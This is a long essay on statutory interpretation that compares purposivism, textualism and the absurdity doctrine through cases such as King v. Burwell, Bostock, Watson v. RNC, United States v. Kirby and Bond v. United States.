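The Affordable Care Act of 2010 combined three reforms. Insurers had to accept everyone and could not charge sick people more. Most people had to buy insurance or make a payment to the tax authority. People on low and middle incomes received tax credits to help them pay for insurance. Several states had tried the first reform alone in the 1990s, and many healthy people waited until they fell ill to buy insurance. In Washington State, premiums rose by 78 percent in three years and enrolment fell by a quarter.

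The act also told each state to set up an "Exchange", a marketplace for insurance, and provided that the federal government would establish "such Exchange" if the state did not. The formula for the tax credit, however, referred to insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". By 2015, 34 states had left the task to the federal government. Four residents of Virginia, one of those states, argued that they were not entitled to credits. They did not want insurance, and without the credits it would have cost them more than eight percent of their income, which would have exempted them from buying it. A ruling for them would affect about five or six million people, according to Justia's *King v. Burwell* (2015).

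Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, ruled against them. In the opinion, which Tax Notes published as *Supreme Court Upholds Validity of Healthcare Tax Credit Regs* (2015), he accepted that theirs was the most natural reading of the phrase on its own. But he concluded that other provisions and the act's overall design made the phrase ambiguous, a conclusion the law professor Michael Dorf defends in *Justice Scalia's King v Burwell Dissent Degrades His Textualist "Brand"* (2015). For example, the act required every Exchange to offer plans to "qualified individuals", defined as people living in "the State that established the Exchange". If only a state could establish an Exchange, a federal one would have no qualified individuals.

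Roberts found the text ambiguous, so he turned to the scheme as a whole. About 87 percent of people who bought insurance on a federal Exchange in 2014 used tax credits, and without the credits nearly all of them would have been exempt from the duty to insure. Only the first reform would then have had much effect in states with a federal Exchange. One study predicted that premiums would rise by 47 percent and enrolment would fall by 70 percent. Roberts wrote that Congress had passed the act "to improve health insurance markets, not to destroy them". Unlike Brewer in the clergyman's case, he did not claim that purpose could override clear words.

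Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, saw no ambiguity. The phrase appeared in seven places where the act dealt with tax credits, and Roberts's reading left the words "by the State" with no effect. Scalia compared the provisions on qualified individuals to a university's instruction that all professors consider the interests of graduate students when setting office hours. Nobody would infer from it that every professor has graduate students. He also thought Roberts had overlooked one of the act's purposes, getting states to run the Exchanges themselves. Withholding credits would give states a strong reason to do so, and the reason would grow stronger as the predicted consequences got worse. Scalia would have left any flaw in the scheme for Congress to fix.

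Roberts is more persuasive about the act's purpose than about its words. A threat to withhold credits works only if the states notice it, and Congress had put this one in what he called "a sub-sub-sub section of the Tax Code". Scalia replied that tax credits often work this way. Roberts's reading of the words is weaker. The trouble with "qualified individuals" suggests careless drafting, but it does not show that anyone used "State" to include the federal government. Adler and Cannon, critics who were involved in the litigation, write that the Court "effectively rewrote" the statute. A purposivist who accepts Hart and Sacks's limit also has to explain how "established by the State" can bear the meaning that Roberts gave it.

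Congress provided for a federal Exchange, so it plainly foresaw that some states would refuse to set up their own. But it may have overlooked how that provision would interact with the tax formula.

### How broadly to state the purpose

Roberts and Scalia both appealed to actual purposes of the act. A judge could describe its aim as improving insurance markets, making three reforms work together in every state, or getting states to run Exchanges, and the answer depends on which description the judge adopts. Critics say that this lets judges pick the description that produces the result they want. A judge can state a purpose so broadly that it supports almost any reading, or so narrowly that it only repeats the text.

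Hart and Sacks knew that purposes exist at different levels and in "hierarchies". Their preference for enacted statements of purpose partly solves the problem of choosing among them, though Stack acknowledges that statutes do not often contain such statements. The Affordable Care Act contained something close to one. Congress declared in the text that the duty to buy insurance was "essential to creating effective health insurance markets", because otherwise people would wait to buy it until they needed care. This is specific enough to be useful, and it supports Roberts's position.

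*Heydon's Case* suggests another way to choose the level of generality. The purpose should be specific enough to explain why the legislature adopted this remedy and not a wider or narrower one. A general wish to improve people's health, for example, would not explain why the Affordable Care Act set up Exchanges. But sometimes more than one purpose is specific enough. Quiet and safety explain a ban on vehicles in the park about equally well, and an electric scooter, which is fast but nearly silent, conflicts only with safety.

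### Bargains and limits

Some statutes may have no coherent purpose to find. Stack describes the argument of public choice scholars, who apply economic reasoning to politics, that many statutes carry out deals for special interests. The textualist John Manning warns that a judge who tidies up a messy statute to suit its supposed purpose may upset a bargain among the legislators. (Critics also argue that judges make more mistakes when they look for purpose.)

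Hart and Sacks told judges to presume that legislators acted reasonably unless there is unmistakable evidence that they didn't, and not to read statutes like a "cynical political observer". Stack adds that they looked for the purpose of each provision as well as of the whole statute, so a concession to one side can count as the purpose of the clause that contains it. This works when the concession is visible, but if the only trace of a bargain is odd wording, a judge may take the wording for a mistake and correct it.

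Even a statute with a clear aim limits how far that aim is carried out. The Affordable Care Act exempted people from its requirement to have insurance if it would cost more than eight percent of their income, although more people would have been insured without the exemption. A judge who always preferred the reading that led to more coverage would gradually undo such limits. Purposivists answer that courts must also give effect to the purposes of the limits, in this case to protect people from a cost they cannot afford.

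They can also rely on the text. The 1539 act applied to leases that religious houses had made within a year before Parliament met, as well as to later ones. A lease made thirteen months before could have been just as abusive, but "one year" cannot be read to include it. Words like "vehicle" and "estate" can be read more broadly, so the text does much less to stop a judge from extending a statute further than its makers chose to.

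## Textualism: applying the words as an ordinary reader would take them

Textualists object that a judge who can stretch "vehicle" to fit a purpose is deciding how far the law goes, which is the legislature's job. They think a judge should ask only what the words meant to a reasonable reader when the statute was enacted. Antonin Scalia, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1986 until his death in 2016, did the most to spread this view among judges. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, and John Manning, a law professor, developed much of the theory behind it.

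### A reasonable reader, not a literal one

Textualists have in mind a reader who knows how laws are written. Easterbrook described this reader as a "skilled, objectively reasonable user" of words (quoted in Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, *Textualism's Defining Moment*, 2023). Scalia called the meaning such a reader finds "objectified intent". *Reading Law* (2012), a handbook by Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, tells judges to keep to a text's original meaning, to "reject judicial speculation" about purposes drawn from outside the text, and not to ask whether the consequences are desirable.

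None of this requires taking words literally. *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation*, an essay that applies the philosophy of language to recent cases, gives the example of someone who turns down a party invitation by saying "I have nothing to wear". A dictionary and the rules of grammar yield only the claim that the speaker has no clothes to put on. Anyone listening understands that the speaker has nothing suitable for the party. A literalist would stop at the dictionary's result, while a textualist wants what a reasonable listener would take the speaker to be asserting. This is why the Supreme Court could hold in 1893 that tomatoes were "vegetables" under a tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit. It also explains the stolen airplane that was not a "vehicle". (Scalia made a similar argument about what it means to "use" a firearm.)

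The essay adds that nobody is a pure literalist, since a reader needs some context even to know that a sentence is a law and not graffiti. Literalism is therefore a matter of degree, and textualists now accuse one another of it. Tara Leigh Grove's *The Misunderstood History of Textualism* (2023) found, in Supreme Court cases from 1789 to 1945, that the justices who spoke of plain meaning also looked at the surrounding text and structure, although lawyers have often attributed literalism to an older "plain meaning" school of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

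### Congress enacts only the text

The simplest argument for textualism is that only the text goes through the Constitution's procedure for making law. Scalia wrote, "It is the law that governs, not the intent of the lawgiver." In the clergyman's case, the Senate never voted on its committee's prediction that courts would read "labor or service" to mean manual work.

Seidenfeld replies that legislators vote on words in order to communicate a decision, so a court must still work out what that decision was. He points to scrivener's errors, which are slips by whoever wrote out the bill. Most textualists let courts correct the obvious ones, even though both chambers voted for the mistaken wording. In a passage quoted by Selby in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains?* (2016), Manning concedes that the procedure identifies which texts are law but "does not tell us how to interpret"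 them. So the argument bars courts from enforcing a committee report in place of a statute, but not from reading the report to understand an unclear word.

### A legislature of many minds

Textualists also doubt that there is any legislative intent to find. Easterbrook wrote that anyone who looked inside legislators' heads would find a "hodgepodge" of views about the public interest, plans for re-election and favours to contributors. Scalia thought that for most questions that reach a court, most legislators had been "blissfully unaware" that the question existed.

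Seidenfeld answers that a group can have an intent in a useful sense. He would look for the reading that would beat each alternative in a head-to-head vote among the bill's supporters. If their views fall along a single scale, this is the middle member's reading. Sometimes there is good evidence of what nearly everyone understood. In 1994 Congress adopted a formula, proposed by the Secretary of Education, for deciding when states could redistribute certain federal school funds. The Secretary meant it to match the method the department had used for eighteen years without objection from any member of Congress, but its technical wording described a different calculation. The Supreme Court upheld the department's method in 2007. Justice David Souter accepted that Congress had meant to authorise it, but dissented because he thought the words could not bear that meaning. In Seidenfeld's view, Souter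 was overriding Congress.

The school funding case is a strong example against textualism, but Congress knew about the practice at issue. Seidenfeld agrees that in most cases courts cannot reliably find any intent. Even so, this does not show that they should follow ordinary meaning, since they could look for objective purpose instead.

### Bargains that judges might undo

According to Selby, the most important argument for modern textualism is that statutes record compromises. Members of Congress may all want to eliminate some harm but disagree about how far to go. If a judge then extends the law to serve its purpose better, one side gets what it failed to win in the legislature. In Easterbrook's words, "What Congress wanted was the compromise, not the objectives of the contending interests."

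Manning goes further, arguing that odd wording may reflect a compromise that nobody recorded, and that a court cannot tell afterwards whether the bill would have passed without that wording. He also bases the argument on the Constitution, which requires both chambers to consent to a bill and gives small states as many votes in the Senate as large ones. He infers that the framers wanted political minorities to be able to demand compromise in return for their consent, and concludes that judges should leave intact what a minority obtained.

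Selby agrees that courts should respect a compromise when there is evidence of one. When Congress regulated the fees of investment advisers, for instance, it considered letting a federal agency challenge any fee that was not "reasonable". The industry objected, and Congress settled on a "fiduciary duty". The Supreme Court later took account of this history. But Selby criticises textualists for presuming a compromise when the only sign of one is strange text. In the litigation over health insurance credits, an appeals court in Washington cited the need to respect compromises when it read "established by the State" literally. *The New York Times* interviewed more than two dozen Democrats and Republicans involved in writing the law, and their accounts suggested a drafting error. Selby sees no reason why the Constitution's concern for minorities should require courts to protect every deal that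 might have existed.

A textualist could reply that some deals survive only if they stay private, so a court that demanded proof would undo them. That is true, but if a court presumes a deal and the odd phrase was really a drafting mistake, the court undermines the rest of the statute to protect a minority that never asked for anything. The bargain argument is more persuasive about how broad a rule is than about a phrase whose effect nobody noticed. For example, councillors in 1960 could have bargained over whether to ban "vehicles" or only "cars", even though they could not have bargained over electric scooters.

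Textualists add that fixed rules for reading statutes let legislators predict how courts will apply a bill and change its wording if they dislike the result. Seidenfeld doubts that legislators can make such predictions, because judges and their clerks often spend hundreds of hours analysing a contested text, and Congress could not do that for every provision of every bill.

### Notice to the people who must obey

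People can look up a statute more easily than they can reconstruct what its makers wanted. On this argument, it would be unfair to punish the man with the pillow in Fuller's railway station, because the statute's words gave him no warning. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 2018, writing that until Congress changes a law, "the people may rely on the original meaning".

Seidenfeld objects to justifying textualism by notice, since few people read the statutes that govern them. He also argues that if notice were the aim, courts would give words their current meaning, whereas textualists use the meaning at enactment. He thinks textualists have good reasons to avoid updating. Changes in usage have nothing to do with the problem a statute addresses, so, like random mutations, they are more likely to do harm than good. But relying on the original meaning makes notice a poor justification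 for textualism, at least for old statutes whose words have changed meaning. Notice also matters more in criminal law, where other doctrines already protect people from unclear rules.

### Broad words and unexpected cases

Scalia applied the textualist rule for unforeseen cases, that the words govern even if nobody expected the result, in two opinions of 1998.

Joseph Oncale worked in an eight-man crew on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico. According to his complaint, three of the men, two of them with authority over him, sexually humiliated him, and one threatened to rape him. He reported this, but the company did nothing, and he eventually quit. He sued under the 1964 ban on sex discrimination, but the lower courts held that a man could not bring such a claim for harassment by other men. The Supreme Court reversed them in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services, Inc*. Writing for the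 Court, Scalia (1998) accepted that harassment between men was "assuredly not the principal evil" that concerned Congress. But he wrote that prohibitions often reach beyond the main evil to "reasonably comparable evils", and that the provisions of the law govern rather than the principal concerns of legislators.

Oncale still had to prove that his treatment was discrimination because of sex and not merely crude behaviour. Scalia also told courts to consider the setting. A football coach may smack a player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field, but doing the same to the coach's secretary could be abusive. Scalia's approach is therefore not literalism. The phrase "reasonably comparable evils" resembles purposivism, since a judge must identify the main evil before comparing others with it. But Scalia used the comparison to explain why a broad result was unsurprising, not to limit the words.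 Brewer had done the opposite in the clergyman's case, using the evil Congress had in mind to narrow general language.

Three months later, in *Pennsylvania Dept. of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998), the Supreme Court considered the case of Ronald Yeskey, a prisoner whom Pennsylvania had refused a place in a prison boot camp for health reasons. Completing the camp would have led to his early release. A federal law of 1990 forbade any "public entity" to discriminate against a "qualified individual with a disability". The state argued that "qualified individual" and the act's references to the "benefits" of programmes did not suit prisons. Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this because some prison programmes do have benefits and prisons admit only qualified inmates to them. He added that if Congress had not thought about prisons, that showed only that it had written a broad law,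 a point the Court repeated in *Bostock*.

### Textualists against each other in *Bostock*

The justices in *Bostock* divided over whether the statute's words covered the case. The justices who wrote the majority opinion and the two dissents all claimed to be applying textualism. According to *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation*, Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with what each term meant in 1964. Discriminating against people meant treating them worse than others in a similar position. "Because of" sex meant that the treatment would not have happened if the person's sex had been different, and "sex" meant being male or female. Under these definitions, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, has treated him worse because he is male. Gorsuch applied the same reasoning to an employee who was identified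 as male at birth and now identifies as a woman.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that this was the literal meaning of the separate words, not the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The essay reconstructs his argument by distinguishing two senses of "discriminate". The broad sense covers any unfavourable difference in treatment, while the narrow sense also requires that the treatment put one social group at a disadvantage compared with another. An employer who fires gay men and lesbians alike discriminates against each of them in the broad sense, but does not obviously disadvantage men compared with women. Neither dissent offered its own reading of the statute, though. The essay suggests this was because no reading would both have supported the dissenters' position and fitted easily with the Court's earlier decisions.

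Grove (2020), in *Which Textualism?*, explains the split by distinguishing two versions of the method. *Formalistic textualism* focuses on the words and their semantic context and allows only a limited set of canons. *Flexible textualism* also lets a judge consider the social setting and practical consequences. She places Gorsuch's opinion in the formalistic camp and both dissents in the flexible one. Krishnakumar, reviewing the article in the online law journal Jotwell, notes that the dissents relied on attitudes to homosexuality in 1964, on later statutes and on the "far-reaching" effects of the ruling. Grove prefers the formalistic version because she thinks it leaves judges less discretion and so eases some of the pressure on them to rule as their political allies want. Krishnakumar doubts that it can restrain them that much.

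*Bostock* partly supports that doubt, because the result depended on which sense of "discriminate" the Court used, and a dictionary could not settle that. But *Oncale* is a problem for flexible textualism. Many readers in 1964 would have been surprised to learn that the act covered harassment between men, and Scalia held that this did not matter. A flexible textualist has to separate evidence of how people used a phrase from evidence of what results they expected, and the same historical sources often contain both.

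### Ballots that arrive after election day

In 1845 Congress fixed one day for presidential elections, the Tuesday after the first Monday in November. It set the same day for the House of Representatives in 1872 and for the Senate in 1914. States had previously voted on different days, which led to allegations that people crossed state lines to vote more than once. Early results could also influence voters elsewhere. In 1845 nearly everyone voted in person, so officials received each ballot as the voter cast it.

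About thirty states count at least some ballots that voters post by election day but that arrive later. Mississippi allows five business days. The Republican National Committee and others sued, arguing that federal law required ballots to arrive by the day of the "election". A federal appeals court agreed. *Mail Ballots* (2026), a short practitioners' note from 600 Camp, explains that the court gave substantial weight to how elections worked when Congress passed the laws. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by five votes to four in *Watson v. Republican National Committee*.

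Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for the majority, and Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, agreed that an election is the electorate's choice of a person for office. Barrett held that the electorate has chosen once voting is complete. Alito argued that the electorate is a collective body that can express its choice only through the whole collection of ballots, so officials must have the last ballot by the end of election day. His reading allows early voting, since the collection is still completed on election day. Barrett replied that Alito had not explained why receiving the ballots should make the choice "authoritative" when officials still have to check and count them.

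Barrett cited general dictionaries from 1844 to 2002, which define an election as the act of choosing. Alito cited two legal dictionaries, including one from 1914 that mentions "casting and receiving the ballots". Barrett answered that both legal dictionaries also define an election as a choice, and that the words Alito quoted describe the practices of particular states. Alito had other evidence of legal usage, including an 1832 Alabama decision that a man could not be liable for voting illegally unless a poll worker had received his ballot. That decision supports his reading, but it concerned what counts as voting in person, when handing over the ballot was the only way to cast it.

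Barrett's best textual evidence was a much later law, a 1986 statute on military and overseas voters. It refers repeatedly to state deadlines for receiving ballots, which would make little sense if federal law had already set one. Alito objected that an earlier Congress could not have known what a later one would enact, and that the 1986 law also covers primary elections, for which the older statutes set no date. Barrett pointed out that one of its provisions applies only to general elections and still refers separately to the date by which a ballot must arrive.

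Alito relied most heavily on historical practice. Some states let soldiers vote by post during the Civil War, but he wrote that none accepted ballots after election day. Yet legislatures extended other deadlines for soldiers. Kentucky, for instance, gave them up to an extra year to respond to lawsuits. He inferred that the states thought federal law prohibited them from accepting late ballots. Barrett found no evidence that any state had thought so. She wrote that the states might have feared fraud or wanted to open the ballots in public, or that a later deadline "might not have even occurred to them". And by 1919, soon after the third statute, Maryland and Kansas were counting late ballots. She warned that if old practice were binding, early voting would also be in doubt. Alito answered that he would fix only the timing of the election, and that people write rules into statutes to keep them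 fixed until someone amends them.

He also warned of fraud and a loss of confidence, imagining a presidential election in which the last ballots to arrive reverse the result by 87 votes. Barrett called these serious concerns but left them to legislatures.

Barrett has the stronger argument about the word "election", since the plaintiffs wanted it to include a deadline that its agreed definition does not mention. *Yeskey* does not help them, because it applied broad words to unexpected facts without adding a requirement to the text. Alito's history is clearer about what states did than about why they did it. The purpose of the 1845 law does not clearly help him either, since a postmark deadline still makes people vote by a common day, although a deadline for arrival might do more to prevent fraud in general.

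Grove's distinction fits the case only in part. Alito's use of social practice and consequences is flexible, and Barrett's focus on the definition is closer to formalistic. But Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion in *Bostock*, joined Alito. Reliance on later statutes also shifted from the dissenters in *Bostock* to the majority in *Watson*. Barrett and Alito quoted the same 1991 opinion by Scalia to support opposite answers on whether later statutes can show what an earlier one means.

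## The absurdity doctrine: when a court may depart from clear words

Textualists apply a statute's words even when nobody expected the result, but most make an exception for absurd results. The exception is much older than textualism. According to *The Absurdity Doctrine* (Manning, 2003), the Supreme Court has accepted since the earliest days of the republic that judges may depart from even the clearest text to avoid an absurd result. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the text is the law, and judges who accept the exception disagree about how bad a result has to be to qualify.

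### The surgeon and the sheriff

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone described a law of Bologna that imposed the most severe punishment on "whoever drew blood in the streets". A man had a fit in the street, and a surgeon opened his vein to treat him. Blackstone wrote that, after long debate, the law was held not to apply to the surgeon.

Nobody is sure that this happened. *Blood in Bologna* (2013), a post on a law and religion blog, traces the story through the German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, who told it in 1672, to a digest of legal arguments from 1516. It may have begun as a law teacher's hypothetical. Pufendorf added that the surgeon had been in real danger, because the statute required judges to take its words "exactly and without any interpretation". The post also suggests that the case would have been harder in the Middle Ages than it looks now. Many people then thought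 that shedding blood was polluting even in a good cause, which is why church law in many places let priests practise medicine but not surgery. If the lawmakers wanted to keep blood off the streets, rather than to prevent violence, the surgeon did exactly what they had forbidden, and applying the statute to him would not be absurd.

The leading American case began on 1 February 1867, when a Kentucky sheriff named Kirby boarded a steamboat carrying mail from Louisville to Cincinnati and arrested Farris, a mail carrier indicted for murder. Federal prosecutors then charged Kirby and his helpers under an 1825 statute, which set a fine of up to $100 for anyone who "knowingly and willfully" obstructed the mail or its carrier. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the sheriff on two grounds, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Field.

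His narrower ground was that the words "knowingly and willfully" covered only people who meant to delay the mail, not someone whose lawful act unavoidably held it up for a while. His broader ground was that courts should limit general terms so that they do not lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence", and should presume that the legislature intended exceptions for such cases. "The reason of the law in such cases should prevail over its letter," he wrote. He cited the surgeon and an old English statute that made it a felony to break out of prison but did not apply to a prisoner escaping from a fire, who was "not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt".

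Kirby's case differs from the surgeon's in that arresting a mail carrier on his route does hold up the mail, whereas the surgeon did none of the harm the Bologna law was aimed at, if that law was about violence. Field excused the arrest because he thought giving murder suspects immunity while they carried letters would be much worse. He accepted that a sheriff who arrested a carrier in a civil case would have no such excuse. As with the ambulance in the park, a more important aim prevailed over the statute's purpose, and a judge who uses the doctrine this way has to compare the two.

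### Open readings, drafting slips and clear words

Judges use the word "absurd" in doing three different things. The least controversial is choosing between readings that the words allow. In 1999 a federal appeals court considered a health-care fraud statute that let judges issue a "restraining order" to stop suspects from disposing of assets. Some dictionaries limited the phrase to temporary orders, while others also included preliminary injunctions. The court chose the broader sense, partly because it thought the narrower one would produce absurd results. Textualists have little objection to this, since either reading is faithful to the text.

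Courts also correct drafting slips, or scrivener's errors. Ohlendorf (2011), in *Textualism and the Problem of Scrivener's Error*, describes an 1876 Ohio statute that reorganised the police and health boards of large cities. It provided that the "officers" of the existing boards of health "are hereby abolished". Lawyers attacking the statute pointed out the odd wording, but the court read "officers" as "offices". In 2006 a federal appeals court considered a statute that required parties to appeal "not less than 7 days" after a court's order. Read literally, this made them wait a week and then set no deadline, but the court read "less" as "more".

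Few people would object to these results, but Ohlendorf thinks they are a serious problem for textualists, who hold that only the enacted words are law. A textualist can prove the slip from committee records, which textualists normally reject, or from the silliness of the result, which requires some form of the absurdity doctrine. Slips differ from unforeseen cases, though, because nobody needed new facts to see what was wrong with abolishing officers.

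The third use, and the one most relevant to unforeseen cases, is to set aside clear words, as Field did on his broader ground. The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about this use. In 1987 it wrote that a judge's view of what is unreasonable "cannot justify disregard of what Congress has plainly and intentionally provided", and some lower courts have concluded that the doctrine never applies to clear text. But the Court occasionally applies it to such text.

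### A taxonomy, and the town that was a museum

Levin, Segal and Stanford, in *Beyond Absurd* (2016), blame much of the confusion on courts that treat several kinds of argument as one. They separate cases where a court resolves an ambiguity from cases where it sets aside clear words. They then classify the second group by what the clear words conflict with.

In *contextual* absurdity, the words conflict with the rest of the law. For example, a statute let "individuals" seek a quick ruling on the president's new power to cancel single items of spending. New York City sued, and although a city is not an individual, the Supreme Court allowed the suit in 1998 because limiting the word to people made no sense in that section.

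*Constitutional* absurdity arises when the literal reading might violate the Constitution. Paul Green lost his right arm in a machine at work and sued its maker, Bock Laundry. The company used his earlier burglary convictions to discredit his testimony. A federal rule of evidence required judges to weigh how far such a record would prejudice "the defendant", which in a civil suit protected the company but not Green. In 1989 all the Supreme Court justices agreed that they could not apply the rule as written. Scalia called the literal result absurd and perhaps unconstitutional, and read "defendant" as "criminal defendant".

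A case from the same year involved *intentionalist* absurdity, in which a statute's words conflict with its legislative history. Congress had required committees that the president "utilized" for advice to open their records. The president plainly used a committee of the American Bar Association, a private body of lawyers, to rate possible judges. The Supreme Court conceded this but exempted the committee, largely because of evidence that Congress had not meant to include it.

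Finally, in *policy-based* absurdity, the words conflict only with the judge's sense of what is rational. Levin and colleagues find this kind the hardest to justify because it comes closest to letting judges make policy. They have little objection to contextual and constitutional absurdity, and would allow the intentionalist kind, if at all, only when the text has other problems too.

Their main example of misuse concerns the Native American Olympic champion Jim Thorpe, who died in 1953. His widow interrupted his funeral in Oklahoma and took away the body. Two struggling Pennsylvania towns later agreed with her to merge, take the name Jim Thorpe and keep his remains. A 1990 federal law requires museums to return Native American remains to descendants or tribes who ask for them. It defines a "museum" to include any local government agency that receives federal funds and holds such remains.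 Two of Thorpe's sons and his tribe, the Sac and Fox Nation, sued the town, which met every part of the definition. In 2014 a federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for the town. The court thought it absurd to apply the law where the next of kin had chosen the burial, or to use the law to settle a family quarrel.

Levin and colleagues, who had filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case, answer both points from the statute. Congress let museums keep certain objects they had acquired with proper consent, but not human remains, and it set up a committee to help resolve disputes over who should receive an item. The same dispute could also arise over remains in an ordinary museum, so ruling that the town was not a museum did not remove the supposed absurdity. These answers are convincing. Congress may never have considered a town with a famous grave, but that alone does not make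 it absurd to apply the statute to one.

### How bad the result must be

Scalia and Garner allow a court to disregard or correct a provision only if the result would otherwise be "a disposition that no reasonable person could approve". Any correction must be limited to changing or supplying a word or phrase whose presence or absence was obviously a technical mistake. In their example, a statute orders the winning party in a lawsuit to pay the other side's lawyers, and a court may read "winning" as "losing".

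*Absurdity in Disguise* (Dove, 2019) points out that this version excludes substantive errors that appear only when a court applies a statute to particular facts. It therefore corrects drafting slips but does little for unforeseen cases. Bologna's lawmakers did not omit an exception for surgeons through a clerical mistake, so someone who follows Scalia and Garner has to protect the surgeon in another way, perhaps by arguing that "drew blood" meant an attack.

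Other judges have used looser tests. Under the English "golden rule", as a court put it in 1836, judges follow the ordinary meaning unless it leads to "manifest absurdity or repugnance". The US Supreme Court said in 1930 that the result must be "so gross as to shock the general moral or common sense". In 1940 it said it had often followed a statute's purpose even when the plain words led to a merely unreasonable result. Applied that loosely, the doctrine differs little from purposivism. Dove suggests that the clergyman's case of 1892 may mark the doctrine's broadest form.

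Litigants rarely persuade the Supreme Court that applying a statute's clear words would be absurd. In *Griffin v. Oceanic Contractors* (1982), an employer had withheld $412.50 from an injured seaman. The statutory penalty was two days' pay for each day of delay, which came to more than $300,000. The Court admitted that Congress had probably not foreseen a penalty so much larger than the wages withheld, but enforced it because Congress had deliberately taken away judges' power to reduce it. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, called the result absurd and would have awarded a little under $7,000.

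Appeals judges split in a similar way in 1990 over a drug statute that seemed to base sentences for LSD on the combined weight of the drug and its carrier. Someone with one dose on a heavy carrier could get a much longer sentence than a producer with hundreds of doses. Easterbrook applied the words and left the problem to Congress, while Richard Posner thought the outcome patently absurd. If experienced judges can disagree this much, the doctrine's value depends partly on how often judges would misuse it.

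Sunstein (2002), in *Avoiding Absurdity?*, argues that agencies should have more freedom than courts to avoid absurd results, because agencies know more about the effects and answer to elected officials. His concern is with rules that work well in most cases but produce absurd results on unusual facts or after circumstances change. His main example is a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to set a limit for lead in drinking water as close to zero as "feasible". Most of the lead came from corroding pipes, and the treatment needed to meet a strict limit would have increased other contaminants. The agency set no limit and required measures against corrosion instead. In 1994 an appeals court accepted this, although nobody denied that a limit was feasible in the usual sense. Sunstein's argument has less legal support now, because it relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies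 that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

### Manning's case against the doctrine

Manning argues that courts should give up the doctrine almost entirely. He starts from its usual justification, which is that if a statute's general words have an effect that offends values nearly everyone shares, Congress presumably did not anticipate that effect and would have prevented it if asked. On this account, a court that departs from the words is still doing what Congress wanted.

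Manning objects that the court is only guessing. It infers from its own reaction how legislators would have reacted, and assumes that the bill would have passed with the exception. As in his general case for textualism, he warns that a judge who removes the bad result may undo an unrecorded bargain.

This objection is much stronger for some statutes than for others. It is hard to believe that anyone in 1825 insisted on a rule protecting murder suspects who carried the mail. By contrast, Congress did change the 1990 law on Native American remains before passing it. The first House version treated all objects alike, and the Justice Department worried that taking museums' property might be unconstitutional. The distinction between remains and other objects may well have been part of a compromise.

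Manning concludes that courts should override clear text only when the legislature has violated the Constitution. He argues that the absurdity doctrine would give judges a power they lack when applying the Constitution, if it were defended as a way to protect basic social values rather than to carry out Congress's wishes. Under rational-basis review, a court upholds an ordinary economic law if any legitimate purpose could conceivably support it. The absurdity doctrine lets a judge appeal to unwritten values to refuse to apply a law that would easily pass that test.

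Manning thinks courts would still have other ways to avoid absurd results. Judges can read the words in context, as a reasonable user of the language would, and in a criminal law "drew blood" suggests an assault. They can also recognise background defences, because legislatures write criminal statutes knowing that courts already accept excuses such as necessity. A statute that does not mention an excuse therefore does not abolish it. Necessity would protect the prisoner in the burning jail, and a similar defence of lawful authority would protect Sheriff Kirby. But Manning acknowledges that these alternatives prevent only some absurd results. They would not have helped the employer in *Griffin*.

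### Two defences

Staszewski (2006), in *Avoiding Absurdity*, rejects the economic theories Manning relies on, which treat legislation as a market where interest groups trade favours. He thinks courts should presume instead that a statute serves the common good. On that presumption, a court that avoids needless harm in circumstances the legislature did not anticipate is supporting the statute rather than disrupting a deal. Staszewski also argues that the doctrine promotes fairness and equal treatment with less intrusion than striking laws down. That is a good answer to Manning's comparison with constitutional review, since Congress can override a court's reading of a statute by passing a clearer statute.

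Staszewski's most damaging charge is that Manning's substitutes bring back the principles Manning wants to exclude. The history of entrapment, a background defence, supports this. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), government agents had induced a man to sell whiskey during Prohibition. The statute contained no exception for entrapment, but the Supreme Court refused to uphold the conviction, citing the judges' traditional role in avoiding "absurd or glaringly unjust results". Judges can now treat entrapment as an established defence, but the Court relied on absurdity to establish it. Manning could reply that legislators can at least take account of an existing defence, but cannot predict what a judge will find absurd next.

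Huang's *Rationalizing Absurdity*, a 2024 *Yale Law Journal* note, tries to answer Manning from his own premises. It distinguishes three senses of "absurd" in the Supreme Court's opinions: too unjust to count as law, too strange for Congress to have intended, and irrational. Huang would keep only the last, so a court would reject a reading as absurd only if its foreseeable effects could not plausibly serve any legitimate aim. This is close to the standard in constitutional cases. The literal reading of the rule in Green's lawsuit is a good candidate for rejection, since it is hard to think of a reason to protect civil defendants from prejudice but never civil plaintiffs.

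This removes most of the inconsistency that troubles Manning but makes the doctrine very weak. The penalty in *Griffin* deters employers from withholding wages, and returning Thorpe's remains would serve tribes' interests. Even the surgeon might lose, because keeping blood off the streets is a legitimate aim.

### Ambiguity as a substitute: *Bond v. United States*

Dove argues that judges avoid absurd results more often than they admit. The rise of textualism has made them reluctant to call a result absurd, so they call the text ambiguous instead. They may then consider purpose and consequences, which they would have to ignore if the text were clear, and can often reach the same result. She calls this "absurdity in disguise". Her evidence is a small set of chosen cases, which shows that courts sometimes do this but not how often.

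The first of them is *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her close friend pregnant. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a 1998 statute that implemented an international treaty on chemical weapons. The statute defined a "toxic chemical" as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Its definition of "chemical weapon" included any such chemical intended for a non-peaceful purpose, with a few exceptions. Bond received a six-year prison sentence.

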